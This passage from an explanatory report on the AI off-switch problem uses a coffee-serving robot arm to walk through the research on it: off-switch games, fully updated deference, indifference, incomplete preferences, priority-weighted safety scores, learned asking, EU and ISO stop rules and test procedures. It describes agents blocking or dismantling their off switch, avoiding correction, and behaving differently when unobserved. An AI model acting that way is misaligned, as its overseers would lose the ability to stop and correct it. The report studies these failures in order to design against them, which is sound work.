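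- act at once: 10p − 10(1 − p) = 10(2p − 1)
- wait: 10p(1 − e) − 10(1 − p)e = 10(p − e)

The gain from waiting is the difference, 10(1 − p − e). It is positive only if e is smaller than 1 − p, so the agent should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the agent is.

| Chance the action is good (p) | Act at once | Wait, no errors | Wait, 10% errors | Wait, 30% errors | Errors tolerated |
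|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 2 | 6 | 5 | 3 | up to 40% |
| 0.8 | 6 | 8 | 7 | 5 | up to 20% |
| 0.95 | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 | 6.5 | up to 5% |

If the coffee arm is 95% sure of its path, 95 of every 100 trips are good and 5 are bad. A person who errs 10% of the time catches 4.5 of the bad trips, which saves 45 points, but wrongly stops 9.5 of the good ones, which loses 95. The arm averages 0.5 points more per trip if it doesn't let this person decide.

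When p is below 0.5, the agent would switch off if it didn't wait, so the gain from waiting is 10(p − e). The same rule applies, because p is now the chance that the agent's best guess is wrong.

An agent that is certain its action is good tolerates no errors from the human who can switch it off. This can be sensible if the agent is right. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool without an adult. What the car should do is in little doubt, and a toddler who pressed an off button would almost certainly have no good reason to, so it would be irresponsible to offer one. This argument rests on the toddler's limited judgement, so it would not apply to an adult with a physical disability.

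The calculation gives the same result for this car and for one that is wrongly certain, so both would act without waiting. "When uncertainty is not enough to make the agent defer" discusses agents that start with the wrong beliefs or become too certain as they learn.

People can also look less reliable than they are. In their two 2025 papers, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon consider someone who has to choose between options they can't compare, such as a quick route that passes close to the laptop and a slow one that lets the coffee go cold. They may pick one route today and the other tomorrow. Software that assumes one option is always better will treat this as error, which weakens the agent's reason to wait. A builder could avoid this by letting people say they have no preference.

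### Why the stop has to carry information

An agent that is uncertain about the objective has a reason to wait only if it also treats the person's choice as depending on U. If it instead treats a stop as a random event with probability q, independent of U, waiting is worth (1 − q) × E[U]. This lies between 0, the value of switching off, and E[U], the value of acting at once, so waiting can't be better than both.

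When the arm is 60% sure of its path and the person errs 10% of the time, the person stops 42% of trips, and waiting is worth 5 points. If lightning stopped the same share of trips, good and bad alike, waiting would be worth only 0.58 × 2 = 1.16 points, less than the 2 points from acting at once. Waiting for the person is worth more because the person mostly stops bad trips.

This also explains why uncertainty makes no difference to an ordinary reward-maximising agent. If an agent can't learn anything more about its reward function, it can replace all the possible reward functions with their average without changing its behaviour. Without further information, an arm that sees a 60% chance that crossing the laptop is worth +10 and a 40% chance that it is worth −10 would act just like an arm that is certain it is worth +2. Both would block the switch if doing so took little effort. The person's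 choice matters because the uncertain arm could learn from it which value is true.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that even a robot that knew a person's objective exactly could lack a fact that the person has. If a child runs into the kitchen where only the person can see, the value of continuing this trip falls below zero, and the person is right to stop the arm. The arm has a reason to allow such stops as long as its software accounts for the possibility that the person has seen something its sensors missed.

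The off-switch game complements safe interruptibility, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say. The game is about which choice is best for a given objective, while safe interruptibility is about whether interruptions distort the agent's learning.

### The general formula

Real actions can have more than two values, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues also analyse a robot whose belief about U follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The person lets the action go ahead with probability π, which depends on U. The incentive to wait is then

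Δ = σ² E[dπ/dU] − |μ| Pr(C)

The first term is the benefit of the person's judgement. In it, σ² is the robot's uncertainty about the action's value, and E[dπ/dU] is how much more likely the person is to allow the action when its value rises slightly, averaged over the robot's belief. This average is large if the person responds to the action's value and zero if they press the switch at random.

The second term is the expected loss from being overruled. C is the event that the person overrules the robot's best guess, either by stopping an action the robot expects to be good or by allowing one it expects to be bad. |μ| is the loss the robot expects each time this happens. If stops carry no information about the action's value, as with lightning, the second term is the whole incentive, and it can never favour waiting.

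As an example, suppose the arm expects its path to be worth 2, and the person follows the choice model from "What a switch-off tells the agent" with β = 1:

| Arm's uncertainty (σ) | Benefit of the person's judgement | Cost of being overruled | Incentive to wait (Δ) | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | Wait |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −0.2 | Act at once |

The same person watches both arms, and both have the same best guess. The less certain arm expects the person to overrule it about twice as often, but it has a stronger reason to allow this because the person's choice is worth over ten times as much to it.

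If μ is 0, acting and switching off are equally good and the second term disappears, so waiting is the best choice if the person has any tendency to stop worse actions more often. If the person tended to stop good actions and allow bad ones, the first term would be negative and waiting would never be best.

### Unequal stakes

The bell curve and the choice model are convenient assumptions, but neither fits the coffee arm well. Its path is probably slightly useful and might occasionally be very harmful. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) allows the robot to have any belief about U and the person to have any pattern of errors.

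They do this by treating the person as a player who is always rational but whose objective varies. With some probability, this player has the person's true objective, and otherwise it has the opposite one. This works because the person has only two options, so a mistake always means picking the worse one. The robot and the player have no conflict when their objectives agree. When their objectives are opposite, one's gain is the other's loss, and the robot should not hand over the decision. The robot never observes which objective the player has, so it has to average over both cases.

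The best choice then depends on only five numbers: the probability that the action is good, its average value if it is good and if it is bad, and the probability that the person decides correctly in each case. The rest of the robot's belief makes no difference. Waiting is better than acting at once if

Pr(bad) × Pr(person stops it) × average harm > Pr(good) × Pr(person stops it) × average benefit

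The left side is the harm that the person prevents, and the right side is the benefit that they lose by stopping good actions.

Suppose the coffee arm's path has a 95% chance of being worth 1 and a 5% chance of being worth −10, because the arm may spill coffee on the laptop. The person stops 80% of bad trips but also 10% of good ones. The harm prevented is 0.05 × 0.8 × 10 = 0.4 per trip, and the benefit lost is 0.95 × 0.1 × 1 = 0.095. Acting at once is worth 0.45 and waiting is worth 0.755, so the arm should wait.

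This person is wrong on about 10% of trips, twice as often as the arm, so if the stakes had been equal at +10 and −10, the arm should have acted at once. The rule that the person must be less error-prone than the agent holds only when mistakes in both directions do equal harm. Where a wrong action does much more damage than an unnecessary stop, even a fairly unreliable person can be worth waiting for. By contrast, a robot that delivers urgent medicine might lose so much from a mistaken stop that it should tolerate very few of them.

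Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that it is unnatural to model a fallible person as someone who wants the worst outcome. This is a fair criticism of the interpretation, but it doesn't affect the arithmetic when there are only two options. With three or more, a mistake could mean choosing the second best, and the model would exaggerate the harm. Their other criticism, which matters more in practice, is that the robot in Wängberg and colleagues' game never learns what the person prefers, so the model doesn't explain where the robot's belief comes from.

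### An agent that learns its belief

In the version by Benavoli and colleagues, the robot first learns from the person's comparisons between options. In their risotto example, the person repeatedly says which of two amounts of butter they prefer, and the robot estimates how much they would like any other amount. It then considers a new recipe and decides whether to make it, keep the old one or ask the person.

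The researchers tested four ways of estimating a person's taste in 1,000 simulations, each with 30 comparisons from a person who sometimes made mistakes. Three of the methods kept track of how uncertain the estimate was, and robots that used them sometimes left the decision to the person. The fourth kept only the most likely estimate, as an ordinary neural network would, and robots that used it never left the decision to the person. The differences among the first three were fairly small, so even a rough measure of uncertainty is much better than none.

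This is a problem for the fast method in "Learning the objective from a push while the robot works", which also keeps only a single estimate. An arm that uses it can learn a lot from people's pushes and still have no reason to leave its off switch working, because a single estimate includes no uncertainty for the person's choice to resolve. A builder who relies on the argument from uncertainty would have to add a measure of how reliable the estimate is.

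*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the off-switch game to many steps and gives the agent a different reason to wait. At each step, the agent either acts on its own or asks, and the person decides whether to oversee it. The agent learns from reward to ask in risky situations and act alone in safe ones, so it doesn't need built-in uncertainty about the person's objective. But whether it waits when it should then depends on the rewards it learned from, which brings back the problem of choosing them correctly.

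### The cost of an uncertain agent

Uncertainty makes an agent more willing to wait, so a designer might want to add as much of it as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues simulated this with a designer who builds robots for many customers. The designer knows how much the value of an action varies between customers, and each robot receives a noisy signal about its own customer. The designer can make a robot less certain by programming it to treat this signal as noisier than it is.

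Making the robots more uncertain strengthened their incentive to wait, but past a certain point it made them less useful. They were most useful when their uncertainty matched the evidence they had. The loss was greater when a robot had more actions to choose from, because a person with an off switch can only reject what the robot proposes, not point out an option it overlooked.

Suppose the coffee arm has ten possible routes, and the person would accept only one of them, which is worth 10 points. The person never errs and stops the arm whenever it proposes another route, so those trips are worth 0. An arm that learns from earlier corrections might propose the right route 80% of the time, which earns an average of 8 points per trip. An arm that ignores corrections and picks at random would average only 1 point, or 5 if there were two routes instead of ten. The random arm still has good reason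 to leave its switch alone, but with ten routes the person would have to press it on about nine trips out of ten.

Waiting can also take up the person's time if the arm has to pause and show its route before every trip, and a confident arm gains little from the pause. In the example with stakes of +10 and −10, an arm that is 95% sure gains only 0.5 points by waiting for a person who never errs, so it should act at once if the pause loses more than that. Benavoli and colleagues show that when communication carries a penalty, a robot with no uncertainty never leaves the decision to the person, even if that person is perfectly rational. They advise people who want to keep a working off switch not to penalise the robot for asking. The coffee arm could also keep moving slowly while the switch stays within reach, which would shorten the delay but give the person less time to judge the route.

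A builder can strengthen the incentive without making the arm less certain. The builder can help the person make fewer mistakes, for example by projecting the planned route onto the table. If the arm is 95% sure, reducing the person's error rate from 10% to 3% changes the gain from waiting from −0.5 to +0.2. The builder can also make the switch harder to block. The game assumes that blocking carries no penalty, but if the arm loses more than 0.5 points by blocking, it should leave the switch alone even when the person errs 10% of the time.

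## When uncertainty is not enough to make the agent defer

In the off-switch game, an uncertain agent leaves its switch working because the person's decision improves the outcome. This holds if the person has all the relevant information the agent has, if the agent's model is right, and if the agent can't get the same information some other way. All of these conditions could fail for a robot arm in a real kitchen.

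### When the agent knows something the person doesn't

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, let the person and the agent each see only part of the situation. In their main example, an assistant program helps someone delete files. The computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system, and only the person knows which. The assistant has some code that suits either the old version or the new one, and only the assistant knows which. All four combinations are equally likely, and these are the values of running the code:

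| | Old code | New code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Not running the code is worth 0. If the assistant always waits, the person has to decide without knowing which code it has. On version 1.0, running the code is worth −1 on average, so they refuse. On version 2.0, it is worth 2 on average, so they agree. Always waiting is therefore worth 1 on average across the two versions.

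Now suppose the assistant runs old code at once and waits only when it has new code. Old code is worth +3 or −1, an average of 1. With new code, the person refuses on version 1.0 and agrees on version 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The overall average rises to 1.75, the highest possible for any pair of strategies. The person makes no mistakes and wants the same outcome as the assistant, yet the assistant does better by sometimes giving the person no chance to stop it.

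If the assistant could say which code it had, the person could choose correctly in all four cases and average 2. Garber and colleagues prove that always waiting is optimal whenever the person knows everything the agent knows. If the agent knows everything the person knows, it never needs to wait.

It would be natural to expect that telling the person a little more makes the agent wait a little more. A variant with three versions (1.0, 1.1 and 2.0) and two new types of code, A and B, shows that this can fail:

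| | Code A | Code B |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
| Version 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| Version 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

When the person sees only the first digit of the version number, the assistant should always wait, and the average payoff is 1. When they see the whole number, it should run code A at once and wait only with code B, which raises the average to 1.33, compared with 1.17 if it always waited. Seeing the full number, the person can refuse on version 1.0 and so avoid the −5, but refusing there and agreeing elsewhere is a poor rule for code A, so the assistant runs code A without letting them decide.

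Giving the agent less information, or letting it send one more kind of message, can also make it wait less. Garber and colleagues construct cases where an agent that always waits almost never does once it can send one more kind of message.

Although the assistant is serving the person in these examples, Garber and colleagues are still concerned that it avoids a stop. They argue that the payoffs may leave out part of what the person cares about, so the agent could be maximising an incomplete score. They leave open how often such cases arise outside constructed examples. Their game lasts one round, and asking carries no penalty.

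The coffee arm might sense the cup's weight, which the person can't see, while only the person knows whether the laptop still works. A builder can look for this problem by sorting the arm's records by sensor reading. If the arm waits with full cups but never with half-empty ones, its private information probably determines when it lets people decide. The builder should then display the cup's weight to the person and check that the arm waits more often.

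### When the agent's model is wrong

Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that one sign error in an agent's reward function can remove its incentive to obey a shutdown command. In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), the framework behind the off-switch game, an agent serves a person's objective while learning what that objective is.

Carey's numbers fit the coffee arm well. Suppose the short route over the laptop is worth 2 if the laptop is already broken and −50 if it works. We can write this as 2 − 52θ, where θ is 0 for a broken laptop and 1 for a working one. The two cases are equally likely, and only the person knows which is true. A detour is worth 1 either way. On one arm in ten, a programmer has typed a plus sign instead of the minus sign, so the software computes the short route's value as 2 + 52θ.

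The faulty arm always takes the short route because it gives that route a score of at least 2. If the person's orders convince it that the laptop works, the score rises to 54, so learning from the person only strengthens its mistake. In 5% of cases the arm is faulty and the laptop works, which contributes −2.5 to the average. The other cases are worth at most 2 each and contribute at most 1.9 in total, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

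Adding a stop worth 0 doesn't help, because the faulty arm can take the stop as evidence that the laptop works and carry on. The proof that waiting is never worse assumes the agent's beliefs about the objective are correct, and this arm's beliefs never become correct.

Carey then considers an arm whose software forces it to halt on command. The person can order the detour and press stop if the arm disobeys, which is worth 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9 on average. But if a faulty arm can plan a route that avoids the area where the switch works, it takes that route, and the average is negative again.

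Carey argues that a shutdown button shouldn't depend on the most complicated part of the software being right, because the button exists for the times when everything else has failed. This is a reply to the possible objection that no design survives every bug and that testing should catch a wrong sign. Carey recommends a small, separate shutdown module with code simple enough to verify, in an agent that has no incentive to remove it.

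A less dramatic error is more likely in practice. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares a robot that follows every order with one that infers the person's objective from the orders and takes the action that scores best on it. If the person sometimes gives poor orders and the robot's model is right, the best inferring robot does at least as well on average as the obedient one in every round. In simulations with ten actions and ten features, an inferring robot's advantage grew, and it ended up following only the orders that were best.

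Missing features can reverse this result, making the inferring robot disobey more than it should and sometimes do worse than the obedient one. Suppose three routes score (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1) on the two features an arm knows about, and the person orders the middle route because it avoids the laptop. No weights on these two features make the middle route better than both others. An arm that picks the route with the highest weighted score will almost always overrule the person, however many times they repeat the order.

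Adding irrelevant features instead made the robot more obedient than it was with the correct list, and it still did better than the robot that always obeyed. A designer who is unsure whether a feature matters should therefore include it, although a longer list also makes it harder to detect a missing feature from pushes.

Milli and colleagues also propose a way for the robot to detect missing features. It obeys its first few orders regardless, and for each one it works out what it would have done if it had learned from that order alone. If its list of features is complete, the result should nearly always match the order. If mismatches are common, the robot keeps obeying. With ten trial orders, this robot did better than the plain inferring robot when features were missing, and equally well when they weren't.

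The test uses the single most likely estimate of the weights. A robot that uses this estimate is at least as obedient to the person's first order as any other robot that infers the weights, and a wrong value for the person's rationality doesn't change what it does. But it becomes less obedient as it learns.

Carey points out a gap in the test. Suppose the software confuses a good action with a bad one and carries out the bad one for both. It will appear to predict the person's orders perfectly, so it will pass. If the good action is shutting down, the robot could then ignore every order to stop.

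### When the agent has learned enough

Even with a good model, learning removes the agent's reason to wait. In the last section's example with stakes of +10 and −10, the gain from waiting was 10(1 − p − e), where p is the chance that the action is good and e is the person's error rate. With p = 0.6 and e = 0.1, the gain is 3. If the person approves the path once, the odds that it is good are multiplied by nine, and p rises to 0.93. The gain from waiting for a second, independent decision is then −0.3, so the arm should stop asking about that path.

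If the person never makes mistakes, the gain from deferring shrinks toward zero without becoming negative. The arm then has almost no reason to leave the switch alone, and a small advantage from blocking it would be enough to make the arm do so.

Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference*, an article on a reference site about AI alignment, develops this into a general objection, which Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute has also defended. An agent that is uncertain about its objective eventually learns all it can about it. From then on it behaves like an agent with a fixed objective, and if that objective is wrong, it has the usual reasons to resist correction. Leaving some uncertainty that no evidence could resolve doesn't help, because the agent acts on the average of the remaining possibilities.

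In Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022), Stuart Russell replies to Yudkowsky that an agent should start with weak beliefs and sharpen them gradually. It could become certain of a terrible objective only if its designer had given the true one a probability of zero. He adds that a slightly wrong objective might be acceptable, because people who got 99.9% of the value they could have had would probably still be much better off than without the agent.

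On this view, losing the reason to wait is harmless if the model is complete and correct. The agent would rarely propose anything the person wanted to stop, and it would still allow for stops based on facts only the person could see.

Yudkowsky argues that nobody knows how to write a learning rule that ends up close enough to human values. An agent with such a rule would be safe to leave running, but it still wouldn't let people change the rule. According to Astral Codex Ten, the main disagreement is whether the agent can end up with a wrong model that nobody can correct.

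The systems in this report can easily rule out the person's true objective by accident. An arm with no feature for the laptop gives that objective a probability of zero from the start, and more pushes and stops can make it more confident in a wrong one. Russell's argument applies to an agent with a good prior, which a fixed list of features usually does not provide.

A builder can watch for overconfidence by comparing the stops the software predicts with the stops people make. If it predicts that people will stop 1% of trips and they stop 10%, it is too confident, and the builder shouldn't let it decide when to wait.

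### When the agent can learn elsewhere

An agent may avoid being stopped even while it is uncertain. Suppose the arm is setting a table and has narrowed the person's wishes to two equally likely arrangements. Someone reaches for the switch. A compromise between the arrangements is worth 5, having the person set the table by hand is worth 7, and having the arm produce the right arrangement is worth 10.

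| What the arm does | Average value |
|---|---|
| Carries on with a compromise | 5 |
| Lets the person switch it off and finish by hand | 7 |
| Blocks the switch, watches the person for a while, then finishes correctly | 9, after a loss of 1 for delay |

With only the first two options, the arm should allow the stop. Arbital adds the third, which is better because the arm gets the information without giving up control. The prospect of learning later therefore gives the arm a reason to avoid being switched off now.

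A designer might try to remove this option by making the agent believe that it can't learn the objective by watching people. But this would also remove the agent's reason to defer, because it can learn from a stop only if people act differently under different objectives.

Russell objects that staying on to watch is itself an action that the person might have reason to stop. The agent should therefore propose staying on and wait, unless it is sure that watching is harmless. In the example, suppose there is a 30% chance that the arm is in the way of something urgent, in which case staying on is worth −10. Blocking the switch is then worth 0.7 × 9 − 0.3 × 10 = 3.3, so allowing the stop is better again.

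This is a good reply when the agent's model includes the harm the person is worried about. If it doesn't, the agent will wrongly conclude that watching is harmless, so the argument again depends on whether the model is right.

A builder could test for this failure in simulation by varying the arm's other sources of information. If the arm waits when the person's decision is its only evidence, but blocks the switch when it also has a camera and old recordings, it was treating the stop only as a source of information.

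### Designs that do not depend on uncertainty

Wängberg and colleagues list several other ways to make an agent accept being switched off. One is to keep it from learning that anyone can switch it off, so it has no reason to resist until it finds out. Another is to make it prefer being off, so that it shuts itself down as soon as it becomes able to cause damage, but such an agent may do little work.

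*Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) set out what such a design should achieve. The agent should shut down when asked, not prevent or provoke a shutdown, build only successors that also obey, and otherwise do its job. For a coffee arm, these requirements reduce to testing whether it allows the stop, keeps the switch working, and still does useful work.

### Compensating the agent for a stop

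In 2010, Stuart Armstrong proposed making the agent indifferent to being stopped. When someone presses the switch, the software gives the agent the reward it would have expected if nobody had pressed it.

In the last section, an arm that earned 1 point per delivery could expect 0.8 points if it left the switch alone and 0.95 if it blocked the switch, after losing 0.05 for the extra movement. If the arm also earns 1 point whenever it is stopped, it can expect 1 point by leaving the switch alone and no longer has a reason to block it.

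Compensation can work even when the objective is wrong, because it follows the agent's own estimate. In one of Carey's examples, it makes the arm with the wrong sign accept the stop, as long as the arm would lose a little by avoiding the switch.

But Carey shows that this is fragile. Suppose the route that blocks the switch is slightly shorter, so the arm gains 0.01 points instead of losing 0.05. Blocking is then worth 1.01, so the arm blocks the switch. It might also take the switch apart to use the components. Indifference gives the agent no reason to damage its switch, but also no reason to protect it or to build one into a successor.

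Raising the reward for a stop to 1.2 points would let the arm earn more by provoking stops than by delivering coffee. The designer could instead set the reward equal to whatever the agent could earn by avoiding the switch. The agent would then be indifferent between being stopped and avoiding the switch, so its reward would not determine its choice. If the software broke such ties by obeying the person, the agent would defer whenever its actions affected the chance of a shutdown, and would no longer do much on its own.

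### Preferences that do not rank lengths of operation

The philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes a different approach, starting from a theorem that *Revisiting the shutdown problem* describes. Suppose an agent doesn't care whether anyone has tampered with its shutdown button, only about what happens as a result. Under several further assumptions, including that the agent has consistent preferences and plans backward from the end, its treatment of the button depends only on which results it prefers. It has a reason to prevent shutdown if it prefers to keep running, and a reason to cause it if it prefers to be off.

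Thornley proposes an agent with no preference between shorter and longer operation. It ranks two trajectories only if they have the same length. The arm prefers whichever of two ten-second trips spills less coffee, but it doesn't rank a ten-second trip against one that someone stops after four seconds. This gives up completeness, the standard assumption that an agent either prefers one of any two outcomes or is indifferent between them.

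A missing preference withstands small changes in reward better than indifference does. If the arm is exactly indifferent between a stopped trip and a full one, adding 0.01 points to the full trip makes the arm prefer it. If the arm has no ranking between them, a small bonus doesn't create one. The arm therefore has no reason to sacrifice anything to run for longer. If blocking the switch makes trips of every length slightly worse, the arm should not block it.

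This design is weak when an action blocks the switch and also improves trips of the same length. If the shortest route passes in front of the switch, the arm may prefer it for reasons unrelated to shutdown. Like the compensated arm, this arm also has no reason to keep the switch in good repair.

Thornley and colleagues tested a training method for this in 2024. Simulated agents collected coins in small grids and could press a button that delayed their shutdown. An agent's reward shrank each time it repeated a run of the same length. The agents learned to vary the length at random while collecting coins efficiently at each length. Agents rewarded only for coins consistently chose the length that yielded more coins. This shows that agents can be trained to choose this way in a very simple world, but not that a more capable agent would treat a real off switch the same way.

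### Strict priority for shutdown

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, gives the agent five separate scores and weights them so that the more important ones always win. The weights below are an example that satisfies the paper's conditions when the task is worth between −10 and 10 and any irreversible step gets the full penalty:

| Priority | What the score measures | Range | Example weight |
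|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Waiting for the person's decision | −1 to 1 | 43 |
| 2 | Keeping the off switch working | −1 to 0 | 23 |
| 3 | Telling the truth | −1 or 1 | 22 |
| 4 | Avoiding irreversible effects | −1 to 0 | 21 |
| 5 | Doing the task | −10 to 10 | 1 |

An arm that acts without waiting loses 86 points on the first score. It could gain at most 44 + 21 + 20 = 85 points from the third, fourth and fifth scores together, and the second score can only favour keeping the switch. So the arm waits, even if it is certain that its path is good and that the person will wrongly stop it.

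This handles both private information and sharpening beliefs, because the reason to wait no longer depends on what the arm or the person knows. It also still works if the task score has the wrong sign, as long as the other four scores are right. But the arm sometimes waits when it shouldn't. In the last section, an arm that was 95% sure of its path scored an average of 0.5 points less per trip when it waited for a person who erred 10% of the time, and Nayebi's arm would always wait in that situation.

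The arm also earns nothing on its first score by acting alone, even when the action is routine. Someone has to approve each step, and the result depends on their judgement. Nayebi proves that an obedient agent can still do harm on average. The proof guarantees a benefit by assuming that the person refuses every action they should expect to be worse than shutdown, and that shutdown itself does no harm on average.

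In practice the agent would have to learn these scores, and small errors matter. With the example weights, Nayebi's formula allows up to a 23% chance of a safety failure if the learned total is off by only 0.025 points. Wider gaps between the weights would lower this upper limit.

The guarantee for tasks with many steps can cover only agents that place very little value on reward beyond the next step. It requires each safety margin to be larger than 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weighted scores' maximum sizes, where γ is the discount factor on later reward. But the margin for avoiding irreversible effects can't exceed the fourth weight, and the first four weights add up to more than four times the fourth weight. The condition can therefore hold only if γ is below 1/9.

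Nayebi also shows that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent, such as one that an attacker has modified, will ever break these rules, though checking a limited number of steps is feasible.

### Learning when to ask

*The Oversight Game* takes nearly the opposite approach, with the agent learning from reward when to ask. A fixed policy proposes each action, and the agent decides whether to ask at the same moment as the person decides whether to oversee. The person can replace the action or shut the agent down only if the agent asks and the person oversees.

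In the main version, the agent and the person share a reward that penalises unsafe actions, asking and overseeing. In one test, the penalty was 50 points for an unsafe action and 0.1 each for asking and overseeing. If we ignore later steps, oversight is worthwhile whenever the risk of an unsafe action is above 0.2/50, or 0.4%.

The test used a grid where the original policy's route led through lava that hadn't been there in training. The simulated person knew which moves were immediately dangerous but not where the goal was, and corrected the agent with a random safe move. Violations fell from about 15% to zero within 2,500 rounds of training, and both players ended up intervening on about 28% of steps.

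A second test used tasks, such as giving guests access to a smart lock, whose instructions left out something important. The agent asked in 99.4% of risky situations and 3.9% of safe ones. But a language model also played the person, and the two learned together, so the result is weak evidence of how well the agent would work with a real supervisor.

The paper also proves that, under certain conditions on the rewards, an agent that gains by acting instead of asking can't make the person worse off by doing so. This is true by definition when the agent and the person have exactly the same reward, but a designer who forgets to mark crossing the laptop as unsafe will still train the arm not to ask about it.

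The model's most serious limitation is that the person can't stop the agent when it acts without asking. The researchers chose this to isolate the agent's own incentive to defer, but a builder should not give a kitchen robot the same limitation.

### Comparing the designs

| Design | Does it allow the stop? | Does it keep the switch working? | Does it still do useful work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty about the objective | While the person's decision is worth more than its own | Only for as long as it has a reason to wait | Yes |
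| Compensation for a stop | Yes, if the payment is right | No, a small gain from blocking is enough | Yes, unless stops pay too much |
| No ranking of lengths | It gives up nothing to avoid one | Not if blocking improves trips of the same length | Yes, in small simulated worlds |
| Strict priority | Yes, if it has learned the scores accurately | Yes, as its second priority | Only with approval for each action |
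| Learned asking | Only when it asks | The model has no separate switch to protect | Yes, if the reward covers the real dangers |

Strict priority is the only design here that gives the agent a positive reason to maintain its switch, and it takes the most of the person's time. A builder could reduce that time by having the agent ask for approval of a whole route instead of each movement, or ask only near objects that coffee could damage. Nayebi's proof doesn't cover the second option, and the builder would again have to list the right objects.

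For a coffee arm, the first test depends mostly on wiring. The direct power switch from "Keeping interruptions from distorting what is learned" passes it, and is close to the small, verified module that Carey recommends. The software then has the narrower job of giving the arm no reason to interfere with the switch or the person reaching for it. Compensation or a missing preference might be enough, provided the builder also ensures that the arm's most convenient route never passes in front of the switch.

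## Testing that a trained agent can be stopped

Whatever design a builder chooses, they need to test both whether the switch stops the finished arm and whether the trained software behaves differently because the switch exists.

### A stop outside the learned policy

Carey's advice to keep the stop separate from the complicated software applies especially to a learned policy, which changes with every round of training. If the switch only sends the policy another input, the arm stops only when the policy has learned to respond to that input. A separate circuit between the policy and the motors stops the arm whatever movement the policy proposes.

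Cutting the power is the simplest way to stop a robot, but it isn't always safe. An arm without brakes sags when its motors lose power, and a gripper that needs power to stay closed drops the cup. A walking robot that has to keep balancing falls over and may hit the person who pressed the switch. So the builder has to decide what the safe state is. For the coffee arm, it is usually standing still with the brakes on, the gripper closed and the cup upright. But if the arm has pinned someone's hand to the table, it should back away first.

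### What laws and standards require

The European Union's Machinery Regulation of 2023 distinguishes three kinds of stop:

| Stop | What the regulation requires | Use on the coffee arm |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | Bring the machine safely to a complete stop, then cut the power to its motors | The arm puts the cup down at the end of the day |
| Operational | Leave the power on, but monitor and maintain the stop | The arm holds the cup still while a child walks past |
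| Emergency | Stop the danger as quickly as possible without creating new risks | The arm is about to hit someone |

The machine must not drop anything it holds, even in a power failure. The emergency stop must work in every operating mode, and releasing it must not restart the machine. The regulation also requires the control system to prevent any change to its settings or rules that could create a hazard, including during the learning phase. A remote supervisor must, where relevant, be able to stop an autonomous mobile machine, which must not run while that supervisory function is off.

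The main standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, revised in 2025. IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* explains that the standard requires an emergency stop and a protective stop, which safety devices such as sensors can trigger. The standard also adds a normal stop that must not accidentally release the load, partly so that people don't use the emergency button for routine stops. Safety circuits are graded for reliability from a (lowest) to e (highest). By default, the emergency stop must meet grade c, which means fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours, and the protective stop must meet grade d, which means fewer than one. The emergency stop's grade may be lower because it serves as a backup.

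Since 7 September 2026, a manufacturer who follows ISO 10218 can presume that a robot meets the matching requirements of the Machinery Directive, the law that the Machinery Regulation replaces. ISO still lists the new standard for robots that balance actively as a committee draft, and BSI, the British standards body, notes that existing standards don't address these robots' hazards.

According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, the EU AI Act requires that the people overseeing a high-risk system be able to interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. The system's design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

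This requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it. The new date is 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as remote biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws cover. The amendment also removed machinery, which includes most robots, from the Act's direct requirements. The Commission must instead add corresponding rules to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

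Rules for AI systems are less specific than rules for machines. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) surveyed forty AI governance instruments and found binding stop requirements in only seven. None of them fully explained how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when the system may resume.

### A test procedure

A switch that meets all these requirements is of little use if the arm has learned to keep people away from it. To test for this, the builder runs the same tasks with and without the possibility of interruption and compares the arm's behaviour.

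One useful comparison is to freeze the policy and run it both with a person standing at the switch and with nobody in the room. The agent may slow down near a person, but it should not take a riskier route when nobody is there. Leike and colleagues built a simulated world around this problem, in which a supervisor is present in a random half of the episodes and the agent can always tell whether the supervisor is there. They compare the failure to diesel cars that behaved differently during emissions tests.

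For the second comparison, the builder trains several copies of the arm from the same starting point, interrupts only some of them, and then runs all of them without interruptions. If interruptions haven't distorted the learning, the two groups should behave alike. Suppose the elbow passes in front of the switch on 12 of 100 trips in the interrupted group and on 3 of 100 in the other. The difference is 9 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 7, so it probably isn't due to chance. The true margin is somewhat wider, because trips by the same copy tend to resemble each other.

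The tester should look for an arm that seeks stops as well as one that avoids them. For example, an arm might drift toward the laptop more often when someone is there to stop it. But *Revisiting the shutdown problem* doesn't assume that an agent encouraging its own shutdown is always undesirable, because continuing might lead to catastrophe. An arm that signals for a stop because the cup is slipping is behaving correctly. The tester therefore needs to record what was happening before each stop.

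The tester should also vary when the stop comes, who gives it and how. It might come as the arm leaves the cabinet, halfway to the table, or just before the cup touches the table. The owner, a visitor or a child might give it by pressing the switch, saying a clear "stop" or saying a vague "hang on". If the arm accepts spoken or remote commands, the tester should also check that it ignores ones it shouldn't obey, such as a voice on television.

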